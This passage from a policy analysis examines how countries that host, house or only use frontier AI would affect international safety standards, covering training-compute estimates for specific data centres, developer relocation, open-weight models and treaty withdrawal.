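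### Hosting, housing and using

A country can host the computers that train a frontier model, house the company that develops it, or use the finished model. These are often different countries. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, plans to use a data centre in Abu Dhabi and sells to customers around the world.

Very few countries have a frontier AI developer. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, counts 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else. More countries will have developers covered by a standard if its training compute threshold stays fixed. The research group Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations to February 2025, but projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also lists a model from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, among those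 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. By staying out, Saudi Arabia could therefore leave a gap in a standard with a low threshold, though not yet in one limited to frontier models.

Hosting is a separate role because developers rent much of their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Milliseconds of delay matter in online gaming or stock trading, but training isn't interactive, so it can also happen far from customers. This flexibility helped bring a data centre boom to Johor in Malaysia (Fortune, 2025).

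Nearly every country is a user, and one that is only a user leaves no model untested by staying out.

### How many countries could host a training run?

A company could train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and South Korea, in about 96 days using 30,000 chips about as fast as Nvidia's H100. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average 40 percent of that speed. Together, they would do 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second. The run would need about 40 megawatts, because each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts.

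Many countries could build a data centre of that size, but 10^26 operations is no longer the frontier. Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, took about 5 × 10^26. *My picture of the present in AI* and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, both posted on the forum LessWrong, estimate the largest runs of 2026 at 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^27. At the fivefold yearly growth reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, they would be larger still. A 96-day run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations would need 390,000 of the same chips and about 520 megawatts of power.

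The table applies this arithmetic to specific sites, assuming that one company uses the whole site for a single run. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same work. All the capacities except the Indian site's come from Epoch AI, including its pages *DayOne Nusajaya* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The Indian site is a 168-megawatt one that Meta is leasing from the Indian company Reliance, according to iAfrica. Its capacity is a rough estimate that assumes as many chips per megawatt as in Malaysia.

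| Site | Status | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 1.3 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Operating | 1,475,000 | 2 days | 26 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Operating | 584,000 | 5 days | 64 days |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Expected December 2026 | 253,000 | 11 days | 149 days |
| Stargate UAE, complete | Projected for January 2028 | 2,021,000 | 1.4 days | 19 days |
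| Jamnagar, India | Due within two years | About 200,000 | 2 weeks | 6 months |

On these figures, Malaysia already has enough hardware for a frontier training run. But Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, and the owner may be using them to run finished models for customers. The UAE should be the next country to have enough hardware, although the estimate for its first phase relies on satellite images from November 2025.

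Frontier training runs may become too large for even the complete Abu Dhabi site. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects runs of 2 × 10^28 operations by 2028, which would take the site 286 days. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile.

India has bigger plans than Jamnagar. Google's three planned sites near Visakhapatnam would have 2.5 gigawatts of capacity, more than the 2.2 gigawatts in all of India's data centres in 2025 (The India Forum, 2026). India also offers a two-decade tax break to foreign companies that serve overseas customers from Indian data centres (Krishnan, 2026, *India woos global tech, bets big on AI data centers*). The evidence for Brazil is thinner because it shows ambition rather than capacity. Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race* describes the country as positioning itself as Latin America's leading digital hub.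 Researchers may also have missed large sites, since Epoch AI's database covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September.

Developers would still have to follow their home country's standards when training models in a country that had stayed out. If the United States required outside tests, OpenAI's models would need them wherever they were trained. The host country's participation matters more for detecting secret training runs. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and send coded challenges to random chips. A late response might mean that a chip was being used for an undeclared training run. If Malaysia stayed out, its data centres would not have to take part in these checks unless the United States made participation a condition of exporting the chips.

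### Would developers move to a lenient country?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises the case for loosening AI rules, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to countries with minimal oversight. If so, one country that stayed out could undo a standard that every other country had adopted, because developers would move there.

According to Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and model weights abroad to escape Washington's control. Taking the chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can restrict without asking Congress. The president could probably also use emergency economic powers to freeze the company's assets and block the payments it needed to make.

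A frontier developer that left a country to avoid regulation would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. If it left its chips behind, it would need new ones from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software. Redwood Research concludes that companies can't credibly threaten to leave to fend off regulation, though they have tried this before.

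This argument depends on what the American government would do, but its use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that it would resist a frontier developer's attempt to leave. Training abroad doesn't put a company beyond American control either if it still rents from American cloud providers.

Staff are harder to keep in the US than chips. In the LessWrong discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a commenter pointed to Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind employees. Another participant conceded that American staff could probably go abroad, but without their employer's intellectual property. A new company in a lenient country is therefore more plausible than OpenAI moving to one. The new company would start well behind and still need a very large supply of chips.

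China also exerts control over companies that move abroad. The clearest example is the startup behind the AI agent Manus, which was founded in Beijing and moved its core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. Meta later agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion, but in April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). A lawyer quoted in Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus* thought the move to Singapore might itself have broken China's technology export controls. According to Wang and Gewirtz's *State control*, Beijing has also restricted overseas travel by some AI researchers.

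But Manus moved mainly because the US was investigating its American investor under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI, according to a source in Anews' *Caught between great powers* (2026). It was not escaping safety rules, and it was selling an agent rather than a frontier model.

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or its training to escape safety rules. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian who created the agent project OpenClaw, complained about European regulation and labour law when he left for the United States, according to Dagens' *OpenClaw founder criticizes Europe's tech climate as he relocates to the US*. However, he moved as an individual to take a job at OpenAI. Others have suggested moves towards stricter rules. In July 2026, Austria hoped to attract leading AI labs to the EU, and *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes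 legal stability as Europe's main attraction after Washington's dispute with Anthropic.

Companies that dislike a country's rules can delay launches there, which is much cheaper than relocating. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 and found that 11 percent arrived late in the EU or not at all. It tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases across the EU and the UK mainly to regulation, especially data protection. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but the European Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models only after the study period.

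Relocation is a bigger problem in businesses that need little equipment. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) studies initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens online. Issuers could move these sales cheaply, and some may have moved them to Europe after American regulators became stricter in 2017. A frontier developer needs hundreds of megawatts of power, and it gains far more from building quickly than from avoiding a test that takes a few weeks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A government that wants data centres can compete on permits and electricity without exempting developers from safety tests.

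The worry about relocation is also less relevant to the standards proposed in 2026, because the developers are already in the US and China, and neither country backs those standards. The EU's AI Act would still apply to a developer that moved from California to Abu Dhabi, because it covers foreign providers whose systems produce output meant for use in the EU. Lawmakers wrote this rule to prevent circumvention, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

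### Open-weight models

A standard for developers can require tests before a company publishes an open-weight model, but it can't control what people do with the copies. If a single country with a strong open-weight developer refused the standard, that developer could supply the whole world with untested models. Right now that country would most likely be China, where companies develop the best open models.

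The size of this gap depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If a standard kept criminals from using a closed model's hacking abilities but didn't cover open developers, its protection might last only about half a year.

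A country that only uses AI can still benefit from the delay before open models catch up with closed ones. If testers find that a new closed model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals have perhaps six months to fix the software before an open model can do the same. They can fix it in time only if someone tells them about the finding early enough.

Governments can also regulate how people within their borders use the models. A health ministry could tell hospitals to use only tested versions. It could publish a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that hospitals could check their own copies. The government could also require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips, and require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. These measures would offer some protection whichever model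 an attacker used, but they wouldn't stop a group abroad from running an altered model on its own machines.

### When a holdout gives members a reason to leave

A country outside an agreement can also weaken it by making members want to leave. Finke considers an agreement much stricter than a duty to test, in which China and the NATO countries limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model. They would raise the limit once they had dealt with the risks well enough. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind might get enough chips to train a model at the limit and start building a data centre. It could overtake the members while they kept to the limit.

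Finke recommends a withdrawal clause for cases like this. Without one, members might have to rely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outside country's progress could qualify, but that might be hard to argue if the negotiators had discussed the possibility. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out. So even one capable holdout could lead to a clause that makes it easier for every member to leave, including for reasons unrelated to the holdout.

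Countries outside a treaty have prompted a member to leave it before. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, originally an agreement with the Soviet Union. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defence against attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, which were not parties to it.

An agreement also needs a way to end if it succeeds. None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

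A duty to test would give members much less reason to leave. Members could keep training larger models, so an outsider that skipped a month of tests would get only about a month ahead.

### Refusal under three regimes

The table gives a rough judgement of how much damage a refusal would do under three possible regimes.

| Who refuses | US-China agreement | Coalition without either | Rival American and Chinese regimes |
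|---|---|---|---|
| A country with a frontier developer | Severe, if a third country had one | Severe, and already the case | Each power can exempt its own developers |
| A country with very large data centres | Moderate, because of the chips already there | Small | Potentially large |
| A large market | Small | Large | Moderate |
| A small country that only uses AI | Very small | Very small | Very small |

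**A US-China agreement**, which the two governments' talks in 2026 did not come close to producing, would leave a holdout with very few places to buy advanced chips, because it would cover both Nvidia, which is American, and its main Chinese rival, Huawei. But chips that a country already has would keep working. The Malaysian site in the table could train a frontier model of 2026's size in about two months without importing anything. If the agreement only required tests, frontier models would become too large for that site in about a year at the current rate of growth. If the agreement limited training, the site could keep training frontier models for as long as its chips lasted. The US and China would then need the cooperation of Malaysia, or at least of the chips' owner. They could tolerate a holdout less easily than the nuclear treaty's members have tolerated India, because other countries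 could download a holdout's model, unlike a nuclear weapon.

**A coalition without the two powers** would rely on its members' markets for influence, so the absence of a large market such as the EU would weaken it most. Countries that host data centres could still strengthen it by joining. If Malaysia, India and the UAE made outside testing a condition for operating large data centres, American developers renting there would have another reason to comply. Those developers could build their next site elsewhere, so the condition would influence them most at sites they had already paid for.

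**Rival regimes** led by the United States and China would give countries that host data centers the most bargaining power. The UAE could warn Washington that it would buy Chinese chips if American conditions became too strict, and Washington might relax them to keep its partner. For now, that threat is weak when it comes to frontier training. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. At that capacity, a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations would take about a year. If Huawei catches up, the United States and China could compete for hosts by asking less of them, and a country that refused both sets of safety rules might still be able to buy chips from both.
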